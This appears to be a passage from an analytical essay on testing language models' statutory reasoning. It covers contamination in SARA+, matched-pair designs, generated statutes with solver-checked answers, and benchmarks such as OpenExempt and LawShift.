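Kordjamshidi and colleagues point out that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which recognized the least of SARA's wording in the contamination quiz, also lost the fewest points on the changed entailment items. We would expect this if the other models had been relying on memory. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o started at 80%, so their scores had less room to fall, and the pattern does not hold among the seven stronger models that took both the quiz and this test. Their lower quiz figures range from 47% (GPT-5.1) to 91% (Gemini 3 Pro), yet they all lost between 9 and 15 points when only the cases or only the rules changed. GPT-5.1 lost 12 and 13 points, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 13 and 15.

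The tax amounts are harder to explain by heavy reliance on memory. When the income and the rates have both changed, a memorized amount is almost always wrong. GPT-5 still gave the exact amount for 74% of the cases, so it must have calculated nearly all of those. Recall could account for only a small part of its original 80%. Scores also fell less on the tax amounts than on the entailment items. If models had memorized SARA's answers, we would expect the reverse, because a remembered "contradiction" on an entailment item may still be right after the change.

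With both changes, the five models with the lowest entailment scores of the 12 were the best at calculating tax amounts. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 70% and 75% on entailment and between 62% and 74% on tax amounts (o1 also scored 62% on tax amounts). GPT-4o got 80% of the entailment items right but only 15% of the tax amounts. The models' memory of SARA does not follow the same pattern, since Claude Opus 4 recognized more of SARA in the quiz than GPT-5.1 did and still scored 85% on entailment.

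Kordjamshidi and colleagues do not explain this reversal. The three explanations that follow are inferences from their scores and from how they built the items.

The false statements may have become harder to reject. The dataset card by Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme includes a case in which Alice's exemptions come to $4,000 and the statement puts them at $6,000. A model with only a rough estimate of the total could reject that statement, but not one that is 2% off. This would mainly hurt models that estimate, however, and the score of GPT-4o, which rarely gets a tax amount exactly right, did not fall. A strong model could also be affected if it attributes a small discrepancy to an error in its own calculation and accepts the stated figure. The closer statements may therefore account for some of the lost points, but they do not easily explain why the models that calculate best lost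 the most.

The balance between true and false statements may also have changed. SARA's paired cases keep the two roughly equal. If a tester changes a rule but not the statement, most true statements become false, as Alice's $5,527 did. If 80 of the 100 altered statements were false, a model could score 80% by answering "contradiction" every time. A model that usually miscalculates would give that answer almost every time, because its figure would seldom match the one in the statement. That would explain how GPT-4o could score 80% despite being so poor at calculating the tax. It would not explain the lower scores of the better models unless some labels were also wrong.

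Wrong labels would come from mismatches between the text and the Prolog. Because the solver supplies the correct answers, a mismatch lowers a model's score when it reads the text but not when it uses the solver. The direct scores on entailment fell while the solver scores held. Either mismatches or memorization would produce this pattern, so comparing the two sets of scores cannot distinguish between them.

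Mismatches or other faults in particular items are a serious possibility, because the scores cluster closely. Nine of the 12 models, from three companies and with very different quiz results, scored between 83% and 86% both with changed cases and with changed rules. If about 15 items in each version had labels that did not follow from the text, a model that read everything correctly would score about 85%. If the faults in the two versions were independent, that model would score about 72% (0.85 × 0.85) on a version with both sets of faults, close to the 70% to 75% that the five best calculators scored. Correctly labelled items that were hard for every model could produce a similar cluster.

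Two results count against this account. Claude Opus 4, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 82% and 85% with both changes, so their errors would have to have matched the wrong labels by chance. And if the altered rates and thresholds disagreed with the Prolog throughout the statute, the direct scores on tax amounts would have fallen much further than they did. Any mismatch must therefore be mainly in the entailment items, perhaps in the statements themselves or in provisions that rarely affect the total tax.

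Errors of this kind occur in other versions of SARA. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, checked nine public benchmarks that ask models to apply written rules. In one of DeonticBench's tax cases, Alice supports her father Bob and should get a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The reference program counts Bob twice and leaves out Alice, but it passes because the total is still $4,000. Another program correctly judges whether a stated amount of tax is right, but it would also accept two wrong amounts because it omits the lower limits of the tax brackets. Such a program can be right on the original item and wrong once someone changes the statement. A language model wrote the DeonticBench programs, whereas SARA+ starts from rules that Holzenberger and colleagues wrote by hand, so these errors are a reason to check SARA+ but don't show that it has errors too.

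Xiao and Cai also found a LegalBench entailment item from SARA that gives the model only an excerpt of the statute, without the tax rates it needs, so the model has to know them already. If any SARA+ item had the same gap, changing the rates would lower the score of even a model that reads carefully, because it would not be given the new rates.

Their largest effect came from the scoring program. LegalBench's scorer for SARA tax amounts deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and rejects it, although the correct amount is $259,487. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. SARA+ calls for answers in whole dollars without symbols, which should avoid that fault.

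The solver scores on tax amounts are another reason for caution. When only the rules change, the model translates the same facts as before and the solver computes the amount, so memory of the old answers should not affect the score. Yet o4-mini's score fell from 85% to 69%, and GPT-5's rose from 83% to 89%. Something other than memorized answers changed these scores, perhaps the prompt, the altered rules or variation between runs.

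Because SARA+ is public, most of this can be checked. Counting the "entailment" and "contradiction" labels in each version would show whether they are balanced. A tax lawyer could check whether the text supports the label on the items that all the strong models missed, which may be only about 15 in each version. For the tax amounts, someone with the models' answers could count how many wrong ones match the correct answer to the original case. A model that answers $5,527 when the new rule gives $5,280 is probably relying on memorized text, either SARA or the rates in the real Code.

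### What matched pairs can show

Tests outside law have handled some of these problems more carefully. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reason better about familiar subjects. They paired the introductions of 100 Wikipedia-style documents on well-known topics with 12 questions each, 1,200 in all. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing names, dates and quantities, which gave 12,000 fictitious questions.

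The replacements follow rules that keep the document coherent. If a text says that 14 casualties included 9 injured and 5 dead, the new figures must also add up. Events stay in the same order, and numbers stay within a plausible range. Fifteen people checked the documents, rules and questions that an AI agent had drafted, and almost half of the question-and-answer pairs needed human intervention.

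Each real question and its fictitious versions form a matched group with the same structure and the same steps of reasoning. The researchers calculate the difference for every group separately:

Δ = (average score on the ten fictitious versions) − (score on the real version)

They then average these differences. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly resample whole documents, because questions about the same document are not independent.

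Matching the questions matters because two sets can differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to memory. CofCA, an earlier benchmark, used one set of questions for real subjects and a different set for fictitious ones. Tighidet and colleagues argue that the difference between the questions could account for the whole gap in scores.

All nine models tested on MemoReason did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, the average fall was between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The questions were new when the researchers ran the test, so the models were not remembering them. Their advantage on the real versions came from knowing the subject. Similarly, a model that knows the real tax Code may find an altered version harder even if it has never seen a SARA case. The effect may be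 larger or smaller for statutes, which MemoReason does not include.

Matched questions also show how individual answers change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5.5% of the fictitious versions wrong when it had the real version right, and 2.1% of the real versions wrong when it had the fictitious version right. Some of the change is therefore ordinary inconsistency, and the average fall is the losses minus the gains.

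SARA+ could be analysed in the same way, since each altered item comes from an original one. GPT-5 got 77 of the 96 original tax amounts right and 71 of those with both changes. If b is the number of cases that went from right to wrong and c the number that went from wrong to right, the standard error for matched cases is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

If GPT-5 lost six cases and gained none, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the fall of 6 points would be fairly convincing. If it lost 14 and gained 8, the standard error is 4.8 points, and the same fall could easily be chance. The total scores do not show which of these happened. They also cover only one set of altered rules, and cases under a single statute share whatever is unusual about it.

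Tighidet and colleagues checked whether models answered questions about fictitious documents with recalled answers from the real ones. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the real document's answer. The share was still only 2.0% to 3.2% when they repeated the check on four models, replacing numbers and dates but keeping the familiar names, which is closer to what SARA+ does. A model can therefore lose points on unfamiliar material without giving the real document's answer.

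They also tried to separate the effect of changing names from that of changing numbers, using 400 questions whose answers stayed the same. Replacing only the names lowered the score of one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, by 3.8 points. Replacing only numbers and dates lowered the score of another, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, by 4.5 points. SARA+ keeps the names Alice and Bob and the original section numbers, so it tests only the second of these effects.

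A lower score on the changed version does not by itself show contamination, even when the two versions are carefully matched. The changed version may be less familiar because the model knows the real subject, or it may require harder arithmetic. If SARA+ changes an income of $100,000 to $93,417, the model has more chances to make a mistake in each multiplication.

### An experiment that would isolate contamination

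To separate contamination from these other causes, a researcher would need two sets of questions that differ only in whether they were published. The researcher could write 2,000 cases under the same statutes and in the same style, randomly assign half to each set, then publish one set online with its answers and keep the other private. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one set is much harder than the other.

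The researcher would then test models trained before publication and models trained after it. Suppose that the older models score 70% on both sets, while the newer ones score 92% on the published set and 84% on the private one. The newer models have improved by 14 points on cases that they could not have seen and by 22 points on cases that they could. The effect of publication is the difference:

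(92 − 84) − (70 − 70) = 8 points

The scores of the older models correct for any remaining difference in difficulty. General improvement affects both sets, so it cancels out too. The comparison also avoids the main weakness of SARA+, because the researcher alters no questions and so cannot make them harder by accident.

An effect of this size is hard to detect with a small test. With 1,000 cases in each set, the standard error is about 2.5 points if the answers are independent, but with 100 it is about 8 points, as large as the effect. The researcher would also have to test a commercial model on the private cases before the model's developer could store them and use them in training.

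If both sets use the same statutes, publishing one set reveals the provisions for both, so the comparison measures only the effect of leaked questions and answers. To include the effect of leaked provisions, the researcher would need to write many statutes and publish half of them, each with its cases.

It is too late to compare scores on public and private cases properly with SARA, because Holzenberger and colleagues released all the cases together in 2020. Someone could write new cases in the same style and keep them private, but would have to show that they were as hard as the old ones. BERT was certainly trained before SARA appeared, but it did no better than guessing, so its scores cannot show whether the two sets are equally hard. GPT-3 performed well enough to be useful for this check, but its training data may already have included SARA.

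## How does a program write a new statute and know the right answers?

An experiment that publishes some invented statutes and withholds others needs many of them, and people write them slowly. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts produced 500 long documents containing new knowledge, including complete legal systems for fictional countries. Each document and its questions took about 20 hours, for a total of about 10,000 hours. Writing by hand also limited SARA to a few hundred cases, according to *OpenExempt* (2026).

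A generator is a program that produces new statutes, facts or questions together with their correct answers. It starts from a formal structure, such as a tree or a set of logical rules, and derives both the text and the answer from it. Nobody has to read the text to find the answer, so the program can produce thousands of questions with almost no human work.

### The tree behind "rolang"

Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a generator of this kind for the invented statutes that they gave to GPT-3. It works as follows:

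1. Choose a width *w* and a depth *d*. Build a tree in which the top term has *w* branches, each of those has *w* branches, and so on for *d* levels.
2. Give every term in the tree a made-up name.
3. Print a subsection for each term that has branches, defining it as any of the terms directly below it. Number the subsections in the style of the US Code.
4. Draw a first name from a list of 30 and a term from the tree, and state that the person is one ("Alexis is a portle").
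5. Draw a subsection that contains a definition, and ask whether it is applicable to the person.
6. Answer "yes" if the person's term lies below the term that the subsection defines, and "no" otherwise.

The "rolang" statute has a width and depth of two. Its top term branches into "soultratessly" and "parkinse". The first of these branches into "oxideney" and "chastiles", and the second branches into "portle" and "frestes".

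If Alexis is a portle, the program finds which sections apply to her by moving up the tree from "portle" to "parkinse" to "rolang". Section 1001(c) applies because it defines parkinse, which is on that path. Section 1001(b) defines soultratessly, which is not on the path, so it does not apply. GPT-3 restated all three definitions correctly but wrongly concluded that section 1001(b) applied because Alexis was a portle.

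A tree contains 1 + *w* + *w*² + … + *w*^*d* terms, which is 7 for this statute and 40 for one with a width and depth of three. The proportion of "no" answers also rises with the width. In a tree with a width of four and a depth of two, each of the four middle terms has only a quarter of the bottom terms under it. If the program drew bottom terms and middle-level subsections at random, a model could score 75% by always answering "no". Blair-Stanek and colleagues prevented this by using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions.

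They also varied how the statutes looked. Some used nonce terms, which are pronounceable made-up words, and others used codes such as "s88". They printed each statute a second time as plain numbered sentences to test whether the legal layout was causing the errors.

GPT-3's accuracy depended on how the question was worded. It scored 77% on "Is section 1001(b) applicable to Alexis?" and 52% on "Is Alexis a rolang as per section 1001(b)?", although both have the same answer in the tree. Every person in these statutes is a rolang by some route, so the second wording may have prompted GPT-3 to agree.

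### GPT-3's errors

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in percent when given no worked examples. Each figure comes from 1,000 questions, except in the last row, where it comes from 500.

| Width | Depth | Statute, nonce terms | Statute, codes | Sentences, nonce terms | Sentences, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 78 | 78 | 79 | 83 |
| 3 | 2 | 70 | 68 | 72 | 69 |
| 4 | 2 | 69 | 66 | 72 | 69 |
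| 2 | 3 | 75 | 77 | 75 | 66 |
| 3 | 3 | 75 | 70 | 74 | 66 |

Over all 9,000 questions in each format, GPT-3 scored 72.6% on the statutes and 72.9% on the sentences, so the legal layout was not the main obstacle.

Nearly all the errors were false positives, in which GPT-3 decided a provision applied when it did not. Blair-Stanek and colleagues count 2,204 false positives among 2,272 errors on questions with nonce terms. Their accuracy figures imply slightly more errors, 2,355, but even then false positives would make up 94% of the total.

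GPT-3's errors were mostly on questions whose right answer was "no", which the overall scores don't show. These made up half of the questions, and GPT-3 got more than 40% of them wrong on the smallest statutes. On statutes with a width of three and a depth of two, it got nearly 60% of them wrong, which is worse than chance, while its answers to the "yes" questions were almost always right. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding what the question asked for, since adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the score on the smallest statutes to 100%.

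### Results from newer models

There appear to be no published results for recent models on these yes-or-no questions. The closest results are in *BLT* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023), which reused the generator for simple look-up tasks. In one example, section 5217 defines a "cleight" as any "baitisolist" or any "roussiont", and the model must find where the statute defines "roussiont". GPT-4 answered section 5217(b) instead of 5217(c).

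On the shortest statutes in that test, GPT-4o scored between 90% and 99% on the four look-up tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 99% and 100%. The test went online several months before the training data for these two models ended, so they may have seen it. GPT-4o did worse on larger trees, scoring between 18% and 72% when the statutes took up much of a 128,000-token prompt. These larger statutes test how well a model finds its place in a very long text, but their logic is no harder than that of the "rolang" statute.

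Besides exceptions, the 2023 statutes lack negation, cross-references to other sections, amounts, dates and vague terms such as "reasonable". Their rules only add people to categories, so once a model has found one route from "portle" to "rolang", nothing else in the statute can change the answer.

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) presents a generator in which later information can change the answer. It does not produce statutes, but its trees of made-up categories are similar to those of 2023. A property of one category passes down to every category and individual below it unless an exception blocks it. If atools are striped, deraws are a kind of atool, and Kitylu is a deraw, then Kitylu is striped. If the program adds that deraws do not inherit the stripes, the answer to whether Kitylu is striped changes from yes to no. If it instead adds that exception for a different kind of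 atool, the answer stays yes.

The program reveals these facts one at a time and repeats the question after each. To get the right answer, it follows the path from the individual to the top of the tree, checks for a block, and returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". The user sets the depth of the tree, the number of branches and the amount of irrelevant information. In another type of problem, sources of different rank contradict each other and the higher-ranked one prevails, much as a statute prevails over a regulation.

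Sadhu and colleagues generated 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. GPT-5.1, run without extended reasoning, scored 93.0% and 96.6% on the two kinds of inheritance problem at the easy setting, and 70.5% and 80.3% at the hard one. On problems with default rules and ranked sources, it scored 64.3% and 55.1%. Gemma-4-12B, a much smaller open model from Google, did better on those, with 87.2% and 79.1%. In some conditions at least one model scored 100%, so the harder settings will be needed soon if they are not already.

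Several models identified a new fact as weakening a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. GPT-3 had similarly quoted the right definitions and then given the wrong answer. A test that grades only the final answer cannot distinguish these errors from a failure to understand the rule.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tests nested exceptions in an invented statute on certifying spacecraft and an invented insurance policy. The exceptions have the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Simpson and colleagues encoded the rules for an SMT solver, which finds values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions or proves that none exist. The solver determined the right answer for each scenario.

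In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft questions correctly. Simpson and colleagues asked it each of the seven missed questions ten more times, and it answered wrong every time. All seven errors were false negatives, in which it rejected an applicant who qualified. They then prompted the model to check each exemption separately. This reduced the false negatives from seven to four but produced 20 false positives, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

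By April, the model with the same name was missing only 1.5% of the questions, although no change of version had been announced. A model may therefore fail consistently on an invented statute and stop failing within a few weeks. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells the solver system they compare with the models. The solver's perfect score does not show that it reads statutes well, because its rules define the right answers.

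### Adding an exception and a threshold

The spacecraft statute is one fixed text, but a generator could add the same features to every statute that it writes. Suppose that it adds this subsection to the "rolang" statute:

(d) Exception. A portle with an income of more than $40,000 is not a parkinse, unless the portle is a dorvick.

The formal rule for "parkinse" then becomes:

parkinse = frestes OR [portle AND (income ≤ $40,000 OR dorvick)]

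The solver can now determine the answer for any set of facts. In every case here, Alexis is a portle. In the third case Alexis is also a dorvick, and Alexis belongs to no other categories in any of the cases.

| Alexis's income | Is she a dorvick? | Is she a parkinse? | Is she a rolang? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | no | yes | yes |
| $40,001 | no | no | no |
| $40,001 | yes | yes | yes |

The first two cases differ only in whether Alexis is over the threshold, and the last two only in whether she is a dorvick. A model that gets one case in a pair right and the other wrong has probably misread the condition that differs. The exception also makes "Is Alexis a rolang?" worth asking, since the answer is no longer yes for everyone.

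The generator can also use the solver to choose the facts. To test the exception, it uses the solver to search for facts on which the rule gives one answer with the exception and another without it. The solver will return a portle with an income above $40,000 who is not a dorvick. Most cases drawn at random would not depend on the exception, so a model could ignore subsection (d) and still get them right.

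Adding a subsection with an amount makes the task numeric. If a rolang owes 6% of income above $12,000, Alexis owes 0.06 × (40,000 − 12,000), or $1,680, on an income of $40,000. If she earns $50,000 and is not a dorvick, she owes nothing. A model that overlooked the exception would answer $2,280, so a grader can identify the mistake from the amount. The instructions also need a rounding rule. For instance, Kordjamshidi and colleagues tell models to round to the nearest dollar, with 50 cents rounding up.

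Dates work like income thresholds, and a cross-reference is a rule that uses the result of another rule. Vague terms are much harder, because a solver cannot decide whether a delay was "reasonable" unless whoever wrote the test has already defined the word, and then it is no longer vague. Generated statutes can therefore test the ability to read complicated rules, but not the judgement that lawyers apply to open-ended ones.

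The original design also has a gap, which exceptions make more serious. Alexis is a portle, but she could also be an oxideney, and then section 1001(b) would apply to her. The answer "no" is right only if we treat everything unstated as false, as Prolog does by default. Some logic benchmarks make this choice explicit. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) uses two versions of ProofWriter, a set of generated logic puzzles, only one of which permits the answer "unknown". Subsection (d) raises the same problem when the facts do not mention whether Alexis is a dorvick, so the prompt should say whether unstated facts count as false.

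### Fixed templates

The 2023 generator prints its statutes from a template, a sentence with slots for the terms. If the template expresses the formal rule correctly, so does every statute printed from it, but any error in the template appears in all of them. For example, a template that reads "an income of $40,000 or more" does not match the rule above for a person who earns exactly $40,000. A lawyer who reads the template once can correct the error in every statute, but only if someone thinks to check the boundary.

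*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) applies the same principle to training data for sorting official communications in Portuguese. A program first draws a specification that includes details such as the legal matter, the type of act and the deadline. Fixed rules derive the right labels from the specification, and the program then produces the text using a stock of openings, closings and other phrases. Training and test data use separate parts of the stock so that they share no phrase or paraphrase.

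Templates make statutes repetitive, and a test can only cover what its generator can produce. PrOntoQA, a set of generated logic puzzles related to the work that inspired the 2023 statutes, had only 17 concept names, and its published puzzles stopped at four or five steps. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning* used puzzles of up to 64 steps, which required a new way of building the chains of steps and a vocabulary of 624 names.

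### Statutes drafted by a language model

A language model can write more varied provisions than a template, but someone has to establish the right answers. In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) generated 705 long documents that were fictional, altered or obscure, some of which set out invented systems of rules. They also generated 4,179 questions with reference answers and detailed marking criteria. A language model judged worked solutions against those answers and criteria, and 21,297 of 25,060 passed the filters. No solver was involved, so if a reference answer was wrong, the judge could reject a correct solution and accept one with the same error. They made this material for training, where a few errors may do little harm. In a test, each wrong reference answer would penalize models that read the rules correctly.

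*CL-bench* also uses marking criteria written by experts instead of formal rules, with an average of 63 per document. GPT-5.1 met all the criteria on 23.7% of the tasks, the best score of ten models. When Dou, Zhang and colleagues withheld the documents, the success rate fell below 1%, which is good evidence that the answers did not come from memory. The same check is useful for any invented statute, although a model without the statute should score about 50% on balanced yes-or-no questions.

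A model can turn formal rules into prose, or write the prose first and then translate it into rules. Either way, adding a solver makes the answers consistent with the formal rules, but they may still be wrong for the text that the tested model reads if the prose and the rules differ. Dou and colleagues could check DeonticBench's programs against known answers, but a newly invented statute has no known answers to check against.

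Language models make mistakes of this kind. *EDGEGEN* (2026) describes a model that read an airline's policy and extracted the rule that a passenger's baggage must not exceed the free allowance. The policy permits extra bags for $50 each, so a solver that applied the extracted rule would consistently give the wrong answer for a passenger willing to pay.

Exceptions seem especially difficult. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) tested whether models could map the structure of real statutes. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro quoted the relevant passages well but often attached an exception to the wrong provision. In the example above, a model might apply the income limit to frestes as well as portles, which would make the answer wrong in every case about a frestes with a high income.

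### Checks on the text and the rules

To catch such errors, a second model can translate the finished text back into formal rules without seeing the originals. The solver then searches for facts for which the two sets of rules give different results. Suppose a statute covers "any portle or any frestes with an income of more than $40,000". The income condition may apply to both or only to the frestes. If the two sets of rules reflect different readings, the solver will find a case where their results differ, such as a portle with an income of $30,000. The author can then rewrite the ambiguous sentence or discard the statute.

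*Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes formally verified law for training legal AI, reports that researchers outside law have reached 99% soundness by comparing repeated translations in this way. The method cannot detect a mistake that all the translations share, so two models that tend to misplace exceptions in the same way may agree on the wrong rule.

A solver can also check a statute for contradictions. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026), it checks whether all the encoded provisions of a financial law can be true at once. This check can miss contradictions in a statute made of definitions, because "every portle is a parkinse" and "no portle is a parkinse" can both be true if there are no portles. The generator should therefore repeat the check for each category, and for the combinations of categories that the questions will use, assuming each time that at least one person belongs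 to them.

Other checks look for absurd results. *Closing the Loop* gives the example of a rule that tax is never negative. A solver proves the rule by searching for an income that breaks it and finding none. If a programmer encoded the levy above as 0.06 × (income − 12,000), without a minimum of zero, the solver would find that a rolang earning $10,000 owes −$120.

None of these checks ensures that the text contains everything needed to answer the question. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) addresses this by having a model check whether the official answer follows from the policy's rules and the facts. If it does, the model lists the rules it needed. *AppSci-Bench* then repeats the check without those rules and, as a control, with the same number of randomly chosen rules removed. If the answer depends on the policy, it should no longer follow only when the listed rules are missing.

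A judging model found that only 28 of 50 official answers about legal compliance followed from the policy. *AppSci-Bench* attributes this to the policy's definitions, which were narrower than those behind the official answers. Those answers came from CUAD, a dataset of annotated contracts. The judging model may also have been wrong about some of the other 22. A generator can run the same test exactly if it has a formal version of the statute, by deleting one rule at a time and having the solver recompute the answer.

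People can also check the results. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for scenarios based on real rules. GPT-6 Astra drafts a small scenario for each rule, then combines the scenarios one at a time. After each addition, experts check that the facts are consistent and that the rules settle the case. At the end, they solve each question themselves. The resulting 240 questions use an average of about nine rules each.

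That much checking would remove most of the advantage of using a generator, but checking a random sample is practical. If a lawyer finds no faults in 100 randomly chosen items, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the items are faulty, provided that the lawyer would have noticed any faults. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 31.2% included items generated by language models. It recommends checking the quality of all items, especially in large or automatically generated sets.

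### Choosing the made-up words

Readers should not be able to guess a nonce term's meaning from the word itself, but many invented words contain familiar parts. *PhantomBench* (2026) creates plausible terms by joining pieces of real ones, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". If a statute used that term, a model could guess that an entermolecule was a kind of molecule without reading the definition. The 2023 words are less suggestive, though "soultratessly" ends like an adverb and "purentiable" like an adjective, and "portle" is one letter away from "portly".

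*QSTRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about space and time, generates words from the three-letter sequences in *Pride and Prejudice*. It keeps only seven-letter words that are at least two edits away from every word in an English dictionary, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one letter. That rule would exclude "portle" for both its spelling and its length. Without the length limit, it would allow "entermolecule", which as a whole is far from any dictionary word, so a generator also needs to check each word for meaningful parts.

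A made-up word may already exist as a surname, place name or brand. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks its invented place names against a geographical database and searches the web for them. These checks cannot guarantee that a name is absent from a model's training data, because outsiders cannot inspect all of that data.

Codes such as "s88" avoid most of these problems but look less like law. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3 scored 73.2% on statutes with nonce terms and 72.1% on statutes with codes, so any hints in the words made little difference to its overall score. Newer models may respond differently, which a tester can check by printing the same tree several times with the words reassigned to different positions. The logic stays the same, so if accuracy varies between these versions by more than chance would explain, the model is responding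 to the words.

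## Can tests built on real law be renewed?

Real statutes contain the exceptions, cross-references and awkward drafting that are hard to generate. A tester who wants to keep these features can write new facts for an existing statute, change one of its provisions, or use a provision passed after the model was trained. In each case part of the test is new, but the model has probably trained on much of the surrounding law.

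*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes several ways training can expose a model to a test. Exposure is "direct" if the training data include the test items and their answers, and "derivative" if they include only the material the items are based on. Writing new questions about an old statute prevents direct exposure, but derivative exposure is almost unavoidable because governments publish their statutes.

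### New facts under the same law

*OpenExempt* generates cases about US bankruptcy law. People who file for bankruptcy can protect some property from creditors. Exemption statutes list which kinds, usually up to a limit, such as $4,450 for a motor vehicle. The lists differ considerably between states, and where a person has lived determines which list applies.

The system works as follows:

1. Legal experts encode the federal exemptions and those of Arizona, Illinois, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin as structured rules. A rule records details such as the limits for single and married people, whether it covers one item or several, and which other exemptions it excludes.
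2. They label more than 500 assets by hand, listing every exemption that covers each one in each jurisdiction.
3. For each case, a program draws some assets, a marital status, a filing date and a history of addresses, within ranges that the user sets.
4. The program describes the case using templates. Language models suggested the phrasings, and a legal professional screened them.
5. A solver searches the valid ways of assigning exemptions to assets and keeps one that leaves the least value unprotected.

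Suppose a person owns a car worth $3,000 and a motorcycle worth $5,200, and the only exemption covers one motor vehicle up to $4,450.

| Vehicle claimed | Value protected | Value left for creditors |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $3,000 | $5,200 |
| Motorcycle | $4,450 | $3,750 |

The best choice is the motorcycle. If the solver tries the motorcycle first, it can reject the car without further work, because the car can protect at most $3,000. This method, called branch and bound, saves a lot of time when eight assets compete for several limits. If the program draws a motorcycle worth $2,500 instead, the best choice is the car, which leaves $2,500 for the creditors. A model that had memorized the first case would get both the vehicle and the amount wrong.

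A set of 500 assets can form 124,750 different pairs, even if nothing else varies. A person decides only once whether a wall tapestry counts as household goods, and every case that includes the tapestry reuses that decision. A wrong decision would therefore affect all of those cases.

*OpenExempt* edits the law to keep the answers certain. It leaves out exemptions that depend on vague standards, such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary". When an exemption refers to a law outside the prompt, *OpenExempt* removes the reference or inserts the relevant text. The statutes in the test are adapted versions of real ones, as in SARA.

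*OpenExempt* also includes a fixed benchmark of 9,765 samples, which its makers used to test 13 models released in 2025 or earlier. They report F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and has a maximum of 1. On the advanced suite, where couples own six to eight assets and have lived at five addresses, no model scored above 0.63 on any task. GPT-5's score for finding the best set of exemptions fell from 0.933 on the basic suite, which has two assets per case, to 0.404 on the advanced one.

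Irrelevant facts caused some of the difficulty. One case mentions a savings account in the debtor's name that actually belongs to a 14-year-old nephew. In a separate comparison, adding such facts lowered OpenAI o3's score on the best set of exemptions from 0.876 to 0.148.

Another source of error was the rule on past addresses. When the debtor had lived at one address, six reasoning models from four companies scored at least 0.99 at identifying the available exemption laws. With five addresses, they all scored between 0.665 and 0.705. The rule may be hard, but such similar scores could also mean that the encoded rule differs from the text in some cases. A lawyer could find out by reading the cases that all six models got wrong. Identifying the right laws also affects later steps, since GPT-5's score for matching assets to exemptions rose from 0.714 to 0.983 when the prompt stated which laws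 applied.

A newly generated case is unseen, but the model may still answer partly from memory because the Bankruptcy Code and the state exemptions are public law. The 9,765 samples and their answers are also public, so anyone who wants unseen facts has to generate a new set.

Nay, Karamardian and colleagues (2023) took the same approach earlier in *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys*. They wrote Python code that fills in the names, facts and numbers of seven types of multiple-choice question on US tax law. In one question, Zahra dies and leaves Dylan a property worth $41,000, with a tax basis (usually the adjusted purchase price) of $33,000. Dylan later sells it for $37,000. Inheritance generally resets the basis to the value at death, so Dylan has a loss of $4,000. A model that doesn't apply this rule would choose a gain of $4,000, which is also among the options.

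Nay and colleagues argue that their questions could not have been in any model's training data because a program had just generated them. That is a good argument that the exact questions were new, but not that the law or the type of problem was. Tax textbooks contain many exercises on inherited property. *Benchmark Contamination* calls this kind of exposure "distributional": the items are new, but their pattern is so common in training data that a model can answer them without the intended reasoning. In some of Nay and colleagues' experiments, the prompt also contained no legal text, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about the law in training.

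### Changed provisions

A test can require closer reading if the tester changes the rule itself. In SARA+, Kordjamshidi and colleagues changed only numbers and dates, but a tester can also change whom a rule covers or what must happen before it applies.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LawShift*, made changes of this kind to test models that predict court outcomes. They divided each article of law into six parts: the person acting, the action, its object, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions and the sentence. They widened or narrowed the scope, added or removed conditions, or changed the sentence, which gave 31 types of revision.

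No court has decided cases under these revised articles, so Han and colleagues used metamorphic testing, which does not need a court's judgment. It checks whether a result changes, or stays the same, as it logically should. Suppose an article punishes theft from a home, and a revision limits it to theft at night. A theft at midnight should have the same result as before, while a theft at noon should no longer fall under the article.

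The models did well when the result should have stayed the same and poorly when it should have changed. Large language models adapted better only when the revision concerned sentencing. All the models did worse when a revision was implicit in the new wording than when it was explicit. Han and colleagues suggest that the models may have been matching keywords.

A model that ignored every revision would produce much the same results. It would repeat its first prediction, passing every test in which the prediction should stay the same and failing the rest. The results are therefore good evidence that the models made too little use of the revised text, but they do not show why. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) interprets them as models falling back on outdated law from their training data. The models may also have learned which facts usually lead to which outcomes, without consulting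 any version of the law.

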